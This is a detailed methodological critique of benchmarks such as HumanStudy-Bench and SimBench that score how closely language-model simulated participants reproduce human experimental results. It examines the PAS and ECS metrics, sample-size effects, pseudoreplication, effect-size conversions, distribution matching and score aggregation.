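The three-way version starts from a different prior probability of agreement. It gives probability 1/2 to no effect and 1/4 to each direction, independently for humans and the agent, so the chance that the two match is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 0.375. The directional score therefore treats disagreement as more likely than agreement before any data come in.

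The right value of c probably depends on the model and the kind of experiment. The replication by Cui and colleagues, in which three language models reproduced between 73% and 81% of main effects, could support a value of around 0.8. But Liu and colleagues report in the second paper that when the human study showed a positive or negative effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one, which is closer to c = 0.5.

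A high c also has a practical drawback. It would give every model credit in advance for behaving like people, which is what a benchmark is supposed to test. Starting every agent at the same neutral value is fair. For any single test with strong human evidence, the choice of c doesn't change which agent scores higher, but it does change what the score means. A score of 0.13 means a 13% chance that the model shares the human effect only if one believed beforehand that the chance was 50%.

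The sensitivity checks in the second paper don't settle this, because they vary the odds that an effect exists but always treat its existence in humans and its existence in agents as independent. They also don't address the original reason for assuming independent data. For classics such as Knobe's, a model's training data may well have included the result that 82% and 23% said yes. If that influences its answers, the model could reproduce the chance error in one sample of 78 people along with the real effect.

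The first paper also defends PAS without relying on prior probabilities of agreement, by treating the score as a smoothed yes-or-no judgment. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a yes-or-no judgment behaves like a coin toss and has a variance of 0.25. Replacing it with a smooth curve makes the result less erratic but pulls it towards 0.5. Liu and colleagues show this with an approximation that works when the evidence isn't too noisy, but the basic point holds more generally, because a number that always lies between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. It seems safer to think of PAS primarily as a sensible scoring rule that reacts gradually to evidence, and only secondarily as a literal probability.

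### Why more answers give a higher score

PAS is based on evidence, so it depends on sample size. Suppose that in a study of 100 people, split evenly between two conditions, about 67% say yes in one condition and 33% in the other. This gives χ² = 12. The agent shows a weaker effect, about 59% against 41%, which gives χ² = 3 with 100 simulated participants.

Since ln 100 is about 4.6, the approximation for tables of counts gives a human Λ of exp(3.70), or about 40, so π_h is 0.976. For the agent, Λ is exp(−0.80), or about 0.45, so π_a is 0.31. The score is 0.976 × 0.31 + 0.024 × 0.69, which is about 0.32.

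Now keep the human data as they are and run the same agent more times. If its percentages don't change, χ² grows in proportion to the number of answers:

| Simulated participants | Agent's χ² | π_a | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 6 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 15 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

With more runs, the agent goes from apparent failure to near-perfect agreement without behaving any differently. I used the two-state formula here, but the three-way version shows the same rise. Anyone free to choose the number of runs could raise the score of an agent with a weak effect in the right direction by adding more. Adding runs would lower the score of an agent with no effect, since a larger sample would eventually make its null result clearer.

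Liu and colleagues reply that the sample size can't be chosen freely, because each agent is tested with the original study's sample size, divided between conditions in the same way. PAS then measures whether an experiment of this size, run on these agents, would support the same conclusion as the original, which is a reasonable thing to measure.

The rule has at least one gap. If the extracted details don't give a number of participants, the language model that drafts the simulation code has instructions to use a default such as 50. As the table shows, the choice between 50 and 200 participants could more than double a score, so it would help to know how often the benchmark relied on a default.

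Matching sample sizes also makes the score depend on how many people the original researchers recruited decades ago. An agent with a 59% to 41% split would score 0.32 if they had recruited 100 people, but close to 1 if they had recruited 1,000 and found the same human percentages. A low score on a small study may mean that the agent's effect is weak, or that the effect exists but the sample is too small to show it. Looking at the effect size alongside the score partly distinguishes these cases.

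A small sample lowers power and also makes the result depend more on chance. If an agent's true rates are 64% and 36%, one set of 78 runs may show a clear effect and the next almost none. Simulation has an advantage over human research here because a researcher can repeat the whole 78-participant experiment many times and average the scores. That would remove much of the chance variation on the agent's side while keeping each experiment at 78 participants.

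### Seventy-eight answers from one model

Matching the sample size makes the numbers equal, but 78 answers from one model are still not equivalent to 78 people.

Aher and colleagues explain that a language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. For a question with a fixed set of answers, those probabilities are the share of runs that would give each answer if the simulation were run infinitely many times. Repeated runs with the same text are therefore draws from one fixed distribution.

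In a narrow sense these draws are independent, and an ordinary chi-squared test on them is a valid test of whether this model answers these two texts differently. But researchers who talk about simulated participants usually want to know something broader, such as whether the agent would show the same pattern if they had worded the question slightly differently, or whether it stands in for a varied group of people. Drawing more answers to the same two texts can't settle those questions.

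One untested assumption of research that gives psychological tests to language models, according to Lin (2027) in *From Prompts to Constructs*, is that statistical patterns in model answers "carry the same inferential weight" as patterns in human data. In one of Lin's examples, a study of moral dilemmas, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Running the first version 10,000 times would have produced a tiny p-value, but the conclusion would still have depended on the labels. Park and colleagues found the same problem with Knobe's story, where reversing the answer options changed nearly all of GPT-3.5's praise ratings.

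Human experiments have a version of this problem. All of Knobe's participants in the harm condition read the same story, so his data can't show whether the effect would hold for a different one. But his 78 participants were separate people, so a quirk in one didn't affect the others, whereas a quirk in a model affects every participant it simulates.

Pseudoreplication means treating related observations as if they were independent. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls it a common failure in this field and recommends several remedies. Researchers can average the answers within each group of related observations, or cluster, and analyse the averages. They can also use a multilevel model, which estimates the variation between and within clusters, or adjust the standard errors for clustering. Whichever method they use, they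 should report the number of clusters and how similar the answers within a cluster are.

The adjustment can be large. Suppose a researcher writes five wordings of each of two conditions, runs each wording 100 times, and gets the χ² of 30 from the last row of the table above. If the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike answers to the same wording are, is a fairly mild 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1 = 10.9. The 1,000 answers then count as about 92 independent ones, χ² falls to about 2.8, and the score drops from 0.98 to 0.30.

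PAS makes no correction of this kind. Adding one to the current benchmark would be hard, because a reconstruction with only one wording per condition can't be used to estimate how much the wording matters. Giving each simulated participant a different age, gender or life story adds some variety, although every profile still passes through the same model. Three of the four agent designs in HumanStudy-Bench could in principle be compared with the blank one to see how much variety they add, though the role-play design adds none because its instructions don't vary.

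Low variety in a model's answers makes the problem worse. In the second HumanStudy-Bench paper, Liu and colleagues report that the typical agent called the chairman's harm intentional in 95.7% of runs and his help intentional in none. With 39 runs per condition, these rates give a χ² of about 70 and a Bayes factor of around 200 trillion, compared with 91,000 for Knobe's human participants. The larger Bayes factor overstates the simulation's evidence, because when a model always answers yes to one story and no to the other, the first two runs provide nearly all the information and the other 76 only repeat it.

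Tests on averages behave the same way. In the trust-game illustration, simulated senders passed $1 more when they saw the report, with a standard deviation of $2.50, and π was 0.42. If the senders were more alike and the standard deviation was $1.25, the same $1 difference would give a Bayes factor of about 12 and a π of 0.92. In the first paper, Liu and colleagues argue that a score should reward this lower variation, because much of the variation among people has nothing to do with the hypothesis, and an agent can capture the cause of an effect without copying the noise around it. The second paper is more cautious and accepts that variation in responses can be meaningful in itself. The first argument works for learning the direction of an effect, but it is much weaker for judging the strength of the evidence, since the missing variation is what makes the evidence look so strong.

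The margins of error have a related weakness. To estimate them, the benchmark repeatedly resamples the agents' answers and recalculates the score. In studies where each simulated participant answers several times, such as the four-round beauty contest, it resamples individual answers rather than whole participants. According to the second paper, this ignores the dependence between one participant's answers, and readers should treat the margins as descriptive.

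Another approach is to count each model as a single respondent. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which compares models with people on choices about invented words, put every item to each model three times and kept only the majority answer. The repeats were needed because GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on 32% of items in one experiment and 36% in the other, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses.

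Taking a majority vote avoids counting repeated answers as extra people, but it wouldn't suit PAS. The agent with 25 and 14 yeses out of 39 would be left with one yes and one no, which is too little data for a statistical test. Getting independent respondents would require another approach, such as using many different models. Even the ten models in HumanStudy-Bench would count as at most ten respondents, and probably fewer, because they were trained on much of the same text.

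## Scoring agreement on effect sizes and on the spread of answers

PAS does not measure the size of an effect, so an agent that exaggerated Knobe's effect could still get a perfect score. Models can agree with people on whether an effect exists and still be far off on how large it is.

For example, in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, 522 people in the United States rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and 244 of them also saw an AI-generated label such as "Unverified" or "Accurate". The labels raised ratings slightly. Three models then rated the headlines while playing the same participants, and all three showed a significant effect in the same direction. The paper measures effect size by partial η², the share of variation a factor accounts for after setting the other factors aside. The table also gives a rough conversion to Cohen's d.

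| | Partial η² | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| People | .003 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | .002 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .001 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .168 | 0.90 |

A yes-or-no verdict would pass all three models, although the smallest one, Llama, reacted about eight times as strongly as people did.

Errors like that can lead researchers to recruit too few people when they use a simulation to plan a human study. Suppose the simulation shows d = 1.5 and the true human effect is 0.5. A researcher needs about 8 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1.5, but about 64 per group for an effect of 0.5. With only 8 per group, the study would detect the true effect about 15% of the time.

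### Pattern and scale in one number

For agreement on size, Liu and colleagues use the Effect Consistency Score (ECS), which runs from −1 to 1. It is a concordance coefficient that the statistician Lawrence Lin published in 1989. The calculation starts from two lists of effect sizes, one from the human studies and one from the agent, and multiplies two terms:

ECS = ρ × C_b, where C_b = 2σ_a σ_h / (σ_a² + σ_h² + (μ_a − μ_h)²).

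Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. It is high if the effects that are large in people are also large in the agent. C_b is a correction for scale, calculated from the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of each list. It equals 1 only if the two lists have the same mean and the same standard deviation.

Take three human effects of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and an agent that triples them to 0.6, 1.5 and 2.4. The correlation is a perfect 1, because tripling every number doesn't change the pattern. But the means are 0.5 and 1.5, and the variances are 0.06 and 0.54, so C_b is 0.36/(0.54 + 0.06 + 1) = 0.225. The ECS is therefore about 0.23. Other agents compared with the same three human effects would do as follows:

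| Agent's effects | ρ | C_b | ECS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 (exact match) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 (halved) | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.6, 1.5, 2.4 (tripled) | 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2, 5, 8 (ten times too large) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 (two swapped) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 (reversed) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (always the average) | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The last agent is off by only 0.2 on average and the tripling agent by 1.0, but the tripling agent scores higher. For planning sample sizes, I'd guess almost anyone would prefer the agent that always shows the average. ECS mostly measures whether an agent can tell large effects from small ones, so a reader who wants to know how far off the sizes are also needs the average error.

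To get one number per agent, Liu and colleagues pool the findings from all the studies and give each study the same total weight. In their printed formula, the weights add up to the number of studies instead of to 1, which shrinks the penalty for a wrong average. If the three effects above came from three different studies, the tripling agent would score 0.39 under this formula instead of 0.23. The formula is either wrong or missing a step, as the code may well rescale the weights first.

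They also ran a more conventional significance test of whether each agent's effect sizes differ from the human ones. Every agent failed (p < .001). With this many simulated answers, even small deviations are significant, so the test could not rank the agents.

### Converting everything to d

The twelve studies report t-tests, correlations, percentages and more, which ECS needs on one scale. Liu and colleagues convert them to d with these formulas:

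| Reported statistic | Conversion to d |
|---|---|
| t, two independent groups | t × √((n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂)) |
| t, paired or one sample | t/√n |
| F with one degree of freedom for the effect | Set t = √F, then as above |
| Correlation r | 2r/√(1 − r²) |
| Two-by-two table | ln(odds ratio) × √3/π |
| One proportion p against a fixed value p₀ | 2(p − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)) |

For example, the short-story part of the false-consensus study has an F of 49.1, so t is about 7.0. With 320 students split evenly, d would be about 0.78.

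The formulas can give different effect sizes for the same data. If 15 of 20 people choose an option and chance is 50%, the formula for proportions gives d = 1.0. Coding the same answers as 0 and 1 and running a one-sample t-test gives d = 0.56.

Inconsistencies like this could distort ECS, probably by raising the agents' scores. The same formula applies to the human and agent results, so if it doubles the human effects in some studies, it also doubles the agents' effects in those studies, which tends to raise the correlation.

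Liu and colleagues recalculated ECS separately for t-tests, chi-squared tests, F-tests and correlations, which avoided converting between types, and got values between 0.11 and 0.16. When they dropped each study in turn, ECS stayed between 0.160 and 0.195. So neither the conversions nor any single study seems to explain the low scores. The values within each type are slightly lower than the pooled ones, which fits the idea that mixing types raises the agents' scores a little.

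Agents whose answers never vary cause a different problem. The typical agent never called the chairman's help intentional, and a zero in the table makes the odds ratio infinite. Statisticians usually add half an answer to each cell. For an agent with 37 yeses out of 39 answers for harm and none for help, that gives a d of about 3.9, while adding a tenth of an answer gives about 4.9. The human value is 1.5. Recalculating within each type of test wouldn't reveal this problem, because it arises within a single type. Dropping whole studies is the more reassuring check.

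### Agents that cannot rank effects

The best ECS in the benchmark is 0.265, from Claude Haiku 4.5 instructed to act as a human participant. A perfect copy of the human population would score about 0.93.

The shortfall comes mainly from the pattern (ρ) rather than the scale (C_b). No agent has a ρ above 0.31, while C_b ranges from 0.35 to 1.00. The best agent has a ρ of 0.29 and a C_b of 0.90. Fully correcting its scale would raise its score only to 0.29, while fully correcting its pattern would raise it to 0.90.

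A C_b near 1 means the effects have about the right average and spread across the whole collection. This can happen even if most individual effects are wrong, as in the reversed row of the table above. I therefore think Liu and colleagues are too generous in concluding that agents have learned roughly the right magnitude of human effects.

The best agent's effects rise by only 0.53 for each unit of human effect, which the paper calls a "dampening trend". But with a correlation of only 0.31, a slope below 1 would be expected even without dampening. Dividing the slope by the correlation shows that the agent's effects vary about 1.7 times as much as the human ones, which fits the paper's other observation that agents tend to produce more extreme effects than people.

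Suppose a health department has five ideas for getting people to attend appointments but can afford to try only one, so it simulates all five and picks the one with the largest simulated effect. If simulated and real effects follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.31, the best in the benchmark, the simulation would rank any two of the ideas correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On average, the department's pick would achieve 31% of the improvement over a random choice that it would get by knowing which idea was best. Simulations are cheap and this is better than choosing at random, but it's a weak basis for dropping the other four ideas.

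The benchmark's ρ may be the wrong number for this department, though. It compares effects from very different experiments, such as anchoring and bargaining, whereas the department wants to rank five versions of a reminder letter. Correlations were much higher within the headline experiment. When researchers split the ratings into 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label, the changes in the models' ratings correlated with the changes in people's at 0.86 for GPT-5.2, 0.85 for Gemma and 0.72 for Llama. Some of this agreement was probably easy to achieve, since anyone would expect "Accurate" to raise a rating more than "Inaccurate" does, so ranking five plausible letters is likely to be harder.

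A high PAS doesn't guarantee a high ECS either. Gemini 3 Flash with demographic profiles has the highest PAS, 0.531, but an ECS of only 0.143. GPT-5 Nano without a profile has the second-highest ECS, 0.253, but one of the lower PAS values, 0.359.

### Inflated effects in 156 experiments

Twelve studies are a small sample. In the largest replication of this kind, *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) reran 156 experiments from leading social science journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. All are scenario-based, meaning participants read about a situation and respond to it. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature Computational Science* in August 2025, according to the management school where the team works (Tsinghua SEM, 2025).

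| Result | Range across the three models |
|---|---|
| Main effects replicated | 73–81% |
| Interactions replicated | 46–63% |
| Significant results where the original found none | 68–83% |

The simulated effects were also too large. Cui and colleagues measured effect size with Fisher's z, a transformed correlation, and the models' values were about two to three times the human values. A human effect of d = 0.41 would then correspond to a simulated d between 0.83 and 1.29.

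The last row of the table is the most worrying. When the original study had found no significant effect, the models produced one about as often as they replicated the main effects that studies had found. If those rates are comparable, a significant simulated result is very weak evidence about whether people would show the effect. It multiplies the odds of a human effect by between 0.9 and 1.2, depending on which ends of the ranges one pairs. A factor of 1 would mean the result carries no information.

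There are reasons to soften this conclusion. Some of the original nulls may have been real effects that the human study was too small to detect. Cui and colleagues suggest that the models' answers may contain less noise, which would make small effects easier to find, and the models' narrower confidence intervals fit that explanation. A replication presumably also has to get the direction right, which is harder than reaching significance. And journals publish few null results, so the 68–83% probably rests on far fewer tests than the figures in the other rows. But even if less noise is the cause, standardised effects two or three times too large are still a distortion.

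Replication rates were also lower for studies of socially sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics.

GPT-4 came out in 2023 and the other two models in 2024, so the percentages describe models several generations behind those of late 2026. Newer models may be better calibrated, since GPT-5.2 came close to the human effect size in the headline experiment, but this evidence comes from only one model and one experiment.

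### Matching the whole distribution

A stricter criterion than agreement on whether an effect exists or how large it is is agreement on the distribution of answers, which requires each possible answer to come up about as often in the simulation as it does among people. Suppose half the senders in a trust game pass nothing and half pass all $10, while every simulated sender passes $5. The average is $5 in both groups, but no simulated sender passes an amount that any human sender passed.

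*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) scores 45 models on this criterion, using 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions that include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires and choices between gambles. The score starts from the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If 90% of people choose A and 10% choose B, and the model's figures are 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.10.

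The score then compares this distance with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

S = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / uniform guess's distance from people).

A perfect match scores 100, a model that only equals the uniform guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In the example, the uniform guess is 0.40 away from people's answers, so the model scores 75.

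The formula is undefined when people split evenly among the answers, because the uniform guess is then exactly right and its distance, the divisor, is zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset. The table applies this method to a dataset of two questions, where that average is 0.20.

| People | Model | Model's distance | Uniform guess's distance | Score from the question alone | Score actually used |
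|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 80% / 20% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 75 | 50 |
| 50% / 50% | 60% / 40% | 0.10 | 0 | Undefined | 50 |

An error of a given size now lowers the score by the same amount on every question in a dataset. A uniform guess would score −100 on the first question and 100 on the second, so it still averages 0. The average over a dataset is meaningful, but a score on a single question no longer means much by itself.

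The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, meaning its error was about 41% lower than the uniform guess's. Ten of the 45 models scored below 0.

For chat models, though, this tests whether a model can predict the spread of answers, not whether it can reproduce that spread by simulating participants. Hu and colleagues asked the model what percentage of a group would choose each option and scored the percentages it stated. When they instead used the probabilities that chat models assign to the answer letters, the scores were much worse, often far below zero. A model may therefore predict correctly that people split 80 to 20 and still give the same answer in every run when it plays a participant.

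Matching distributions closely doesn't guarantee matching effects either. Suppose 55% of people say yes in one condition and 45% in another. A model that predicts 50% in both is off by only 5 points each time but shows no effect. A model that predicts 75% and 65% is off by 20 points each time but gets the 10-point difference exactly right. SimBench hardly tests for differences between conditions. For example, Hu and colleagues left out Many Labs 2 because of its complex treatment conditions.

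### Right effect, wrong spread

Total variation distance also ignores how far apart two answers are. If everyone rates a headline 6, a model that always answers 5 and a model that always answers 0 both get the maximum distance of 1. The Wasserstein distance measures how far answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other, so it is 1 for the first model and 6 for the second.

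Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, used it alongside ordinary hypothesis tests on the same answers, which few studies have done. They took nine experiments in operations management, the study of how firms handle stock, prices and supply. The human data came from a replication project published in 2023, in which at least two research teams repeated each experiment. They ran 11 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on the same tasks and collected as many simulated observations as there were human ones.

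The models did fairly well on the hypothesis tests. The nine experiments contain 13 hypotheses, and the 11 models' results supported the human conclusion in 94 of the 143 model-hypothesis pairs (66%), even though Zhang and colleagues required p < .01. The two best models replicated seven of the nine experiments in full. Experiments in which participants affect each other were harder, and no model fully reproduced the one about queues, where customers must infer a product's quality from the length of the wait.

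All 11 models matched the distributions of people's answers badly. One of the easiest experiments for them was the newsvendor problem, in which someone orders stock before knowing demand and has to throw away whatever doesn't sell. People order too little of high-profit products and too much of low-profit ones, and ten of the 11 models passed the test for each of these biases. But people's orders for the high-profit product covered a wide range, while those from four of the strongest models clustered around a few values.

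For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance in four of the nine experiments. In two others, including the one on queues, most of the error came from a wrong average.

A model can pass a test for a human effect and still get the size of that effect wrong, as one forecasting experiment shows. Participants predicted demand from past figures, and the researchers estimated how strongly they reacted to their last error, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adjusting by the full amount. The ideal reaction was 0 in a stable market and 0.94 in an unstable one. People overreacted in the stable market (0.59) and underreacted slightly in the unstable one (0.89). All 11 models passed the tests for both effects, but GPT-4's reactions were 0.16 and 0.33. Its overreaction was less than a third of the human one, and its underreaction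 was about twelve times the human one.

One reason the answers are so concentrated seems to be that a model settles on a number and sticks to it. Zhang and colleagues had another model rate the Llama model's written reasoning. Simulated participants who justified repeating the same action round after round tended to match people's spread worse. People, by contrast, chase recent demand and change course after a bad round, even when they shouldn't. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first often brought its average closer to the human one but did little for the spread. Adjusting the settings that control randomness helped more consistently, though tuning them requires human data for comparison.

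The spread can matter more than the average for practical decisions. A supplier who can produce 100 units per order can meet every order from a buyer who always orders 100. If the buyer instead orders 50 half the time and 150 the other half, the average is still 100, but the supplier can't deliver a quarter of the units ordered. A simulation with the right average but too little spread would miss or understate this shortfall.

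### When is the spread just noise?

Liu and colleagues considered distribution measures for HumanStudy-Bench and decided against them. They argue mainly that such measures would reward an agent for copying irrelevant noise, and they use the same argument to defend agents whose answers vary little. They also object that effect sizes and distances come in different units. For example, a Wasserstein distance in dollars can't be averaged with one in rating points.

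The units are the smaller problem. SimBench gets around it by dividing by the error of a uniform guess.

The argument about noise is partly right. Seven of Knobe's participants denied that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and we can't tell why from the counts alone. If they misread the story, an agent that reproduced their answers would only be copying a mistake. But some of them may have believed, on reflection, that side effects are never intentional, and in that case an agent that never gave their answer would miss a real disagreement.

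In some experiments, however, the spread of answers is the finding. One example from the benchmark is the beauty contest. In one version, by Rosemarie Nagel, the target is two thirds of the average guess. Someone who expects the others to average 50, the middle of the range, will guess 33. Someone who expects the others to guess 33 will guess 22. Nagel found that first guesses clustered around a few such steps, which is evidence about how many steps ahead people reason.

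Compare an idealised human group with two imaginary agents:

| | Guesses | Average | Wasserstein distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Half 33.3, half 22.2 | 27.8 | 0 |
| Agent A | All 27.8 | 27.8 | 5.6 |
| Agent B | Half 40, half 26.7 | 33.3 | 5.6 |

Agent A gets the average exactly right but doesn't reason in steps. Agent B reasons in the same steps as people but starts from 60 instead of 50. A test on averages would score Agent A higher, even though the experiment was about the steps. So the noise argument can't justify ignoring the spread in general.

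But the Wasserstein distance doesn't favour Agent B either, since it gives both agents the same error. Total variation distance would also score them equally, because neither agent ever makes a guess that people made. Separating the agents requires a test of the clusters themselves, such as whether guesses fall into separate groups whose centres differ by a factor of two thirds. Liu and colleagues seem to accept this in practice, since they say their evaluation of the beauty contest targets clustering and the movement of guesses over the rounds, not the exact distribution.

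The study of groups formed by a coin toss also needs variation, in its case to split students at the median by how strongly they identify with their group. If all 94 simulated students identified equally strongly, the split could not separate them, and nobody could test the finding.

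## Combining scores across tests, findings and studies

HumanStudy-Bench combines the many test scores from its twelve studies into one number per agent for its leaderboard. It combines test scores into a score for each finding (such as the framing effect), finding scores into a score for each study, and study scores into a total. The last step is an ordinary average. In the first paper's version, the two earlier steps can turn one success and two failures into a near-perfect score.

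### How one success can hide two failures

In the first paper, Liu and colleagues combine the tests within a finding like this:

1. Stretch each test's score A, which runs from 0 to 1, to run from −1 to 1: r = 2A − 1.
2. Apply Fisher's z-transformation: z = arctanh(r).
3. Average z over the tests.
4. Convert back to the original scale: score = (tanh(average z) + 1)/2.

The second step simplifies because arctanh(2A − 1) = ½ ln(A/(1 − A)), which is half the log-odds of A. The procedure therefore amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds.

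Suppose a finding has three tests, with scores of 0.99999999, 0.2 and 0.2. The odds of agreement are 100 million to 1 on the first test and 1 to 4 on each of the others. Multiplying the three odds gives 6.25 million, and the cube root is about 184. Odds of 184 to 1 correspond to a combined score of 0.99, while the ordinary average of the three scores is 0.47.

| Test scores | Ordinary average | Average of log-odds |
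|---|---|---|
| 0.99999999, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 0.999, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 0.00000001, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

The first two rows differ by less than 0.001 on a single test, but their combined scores differ by 0.19. The last row shows that an overwhelming failure can also hide two successes.

A score of 0.99999999 is plausible. It requires Bayes factors of a few hundred million for both the human and the model data, and the human data in the short-story part of the false-consensus study reach that range.

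Fisher's transformation was made for correlations, whose sampling error shrinks as they approach 1 or −1. It makes that error roughly constant, which is why Liu and colleagues call it variance-stabilizing. That reasoning doesn't apply to 2A − 1, which isn't a correlation between two sets of measurements. Unlike a correlation, the log of a Bayes factor varies more from sample to sample when the effect is strong.

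The February 2026 version of the first paper also has a misplaced bracket in its main text. It gives the formula as ½ tanh(…) + 1, which would give the three tests above a combined score of 1.49. The formula in the appendix is correct.

The main text and the appendix have a more consequential mismatch in how they combine finding scores into a study score. The main text weights each of a study's N findings by 1/N, which appears to mean an ordinary average, while the appendix again averages log-odds. For a study with two findings scored 0.99 and 0.2, the main text would give 0.60 and the appendix 0.83.

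In the second paper, Liu and colleagues drop the log-odds and use ordinary averages at every level, so that scores near 0 or 1 no longer dominate and extreme scores no longer need a cap. Averaging log-odds requires a cap because a score of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, and capping scores at 0.999 instead of 0.99999999 would move the first row of the table to the second.

The ordinary average is also easy to interpret. If each test score is the probability that the agent and humans agree on that test, the average is the expected share of tests on which they agree, even if the tests depend on each other. This is not exactly true of a study's score, which averages the scores of findings that may have different numbers of tests. If one finding has nine tests that all score 1 and another has a single test that scores 0, the study scores 0.5, although the agent agrees with humans on nine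 of the ten tests.

The second paper also corrects the weights for effect sizes, which now add up to 1, unlike those in the first paper's printed formula. Each test's weight in ECS is 1/(K × H × T), where K is the number of studies, H the number of findings in the study and T the number of tests in the finding, counting only those with usable effect sizes.

### Ambiguous tests still count

Neither method solves the problem of weak human evidence, because a test that gives every agent about 0.5 still counts in the average. An agent that scores 0.9 on two informative tests averages 0.9. Adding a third test scored 0.5 lowers the ordinary average to 0.77. The log-odds average falls to 0.81, because the third test adds nothing to the sum but still increases the number of tests it is divided by.

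An agent that scores 0.1 on the two informative tests would rise to 0.23 in the same way. Ambiguous tests therefore reduce the differences between agents' scores. If the human probability of an effect is 0.6, every agent must score between 0.4 and 0.6 on that test.

One remedy would be to weight each test by the width of the range its human data allow. Here the width would be 0.2, compared with almost 1 for Knobe's chairman. These weights would depend only on the published results, so nobody could change them by running more simulations.

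### The case against weighting by precision

Meta-analysts, who pool studies of the same question, usually give more weight to studies with smaller errors. Liu and colleagues reject this weighting for two reasons. First, a meta-analysis estimates one shared quantity, whereas a benchmark covers different tasks, so the weighting would let one large study dominate and hide failures on small ones. Second, researchers choose how many participants to simulate, so anyone with a large computing budget could gain influence over the score by simulating more.

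The first reason holds for only one kind of meta-analysis. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true values differ between studies, and when they differ a lot, it weights the studies almost equally. In this benchmark, an agent's true study scores have a standard deviation of roughly 0.27. At that value, a study measured without error would get only about 14% more weight than one with a standard error of 0.10. Equal weights are therefore close to what a careful meta-analyst would use.

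The second reason is also sound, but the first paper's method is inconsistent with it. Evidence grows with sample size, and an average of log-odds gives strong evidence more weight. For example, a finding might have two tests. On the first, about 67% of both people and simulated participants say yes in one condition and 33% in the other. On the second, the agent fails badly and scores 0.01.

| Participants in the successful test (human and simulated) | Its score | Ordinary average | Average of log-odds |
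|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | Almost 1 | 0.50 | Almost 1 |

With 1,000 participants, the successful test leaves the failed one with no effect on the combined score. Liu and colleagues wanted to keep large samples from dominating, but here they dominate through the transformation instead of the weights.

The first paper describes unweighted averaging as "decoupled from simulation volume". The second paper states more carefully that equal weights stop the number of simulated participants from determining a study's weight, but that this number still affects each test's score.

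### What equal weights assume

Giving each study a twelfth of the total treats a publication as the natural unit, though how researchers divide their work into publications is partly an accident. Knobe's paper, with two stories, counts the same as the representativeness paper, with nine substudies. If Knobe had published the chairman and lieutenant stories separately, together they would have made up two thirteenths of the total instead of one twelfth.

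The weight of a single finding varies even more. In the second paper, each of the trust game's four findings counts for 1/48 of the total, while the one finding used from the prisoner's dilemma paper counts for 1/12. That finding has four times the weight only because the others from its paper lacked follow-up evidence.

Equal weights are harmless for summarizing how an agent did on these twelve studies. But Liu and colleagues describe each study as "an independent unit of capability" and the total as a measure of general capability, which requires the twelve to resemble a fair sample of the experiments people might want to simulate. They don't, because the designers picked well-known experiments that work as text. Someone who wants to simulate bargaining should care about perhaps two of the twelve, and someone who wants to simulate patients choosing a treatment might care mostly about framing.

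### Four sources of error

Liu and colleagues report a standard error for every total. They estimate each study's standard error from 200 rounds of the resampling described earlier, then combine the 12 standard errors using the usual formula for an average, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, divided by 12. The standard errors of the totals range from 0.0003 to 0.0146.

These errors reflect only random variation in the answers a run produces, and they can mislead even about that. The smallest, 0.0003, is for Gemini 3 Flash with role-play instructions. Resampling a set of identical answers always returns the same set, so a tiny error may only mean that the agent's answers hardly vary.

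A second source of error is the run itself. Liu and colleagues write that testing an agent again would barely change its score, but two of their own tables suggest otherwise. One gives the main results, and the other shows how scores change with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Both include the model Gemma 4 26b at a temperature of 1.0:

| Instructions | Main results | Temperature table | Difference | Reported error |
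|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.352 | 0.321 | −0.030 | 0.003 |
| Role-play | 0.349 | 0.353 | +0.003 | 0.007 |
| Demographic profile | 0.375 | 0.395 | +0.020 | 0.009 |
| Backstory | 0.387 | 0.426 | +0.039 | 0.008 |

The stated model, instructions and temperature are the same for both tables. New backstories could explain the difference in the last row but not in the first, where the agent has no backstory. In the February version, the corresponding numbers for another model, Mistral Small Creative, match to four decimal places, so both tables evidently used the same run for that model. The mismatch for Gemma probably means that either Liu and colleagues ran it twice or something changed between the tables without a note.

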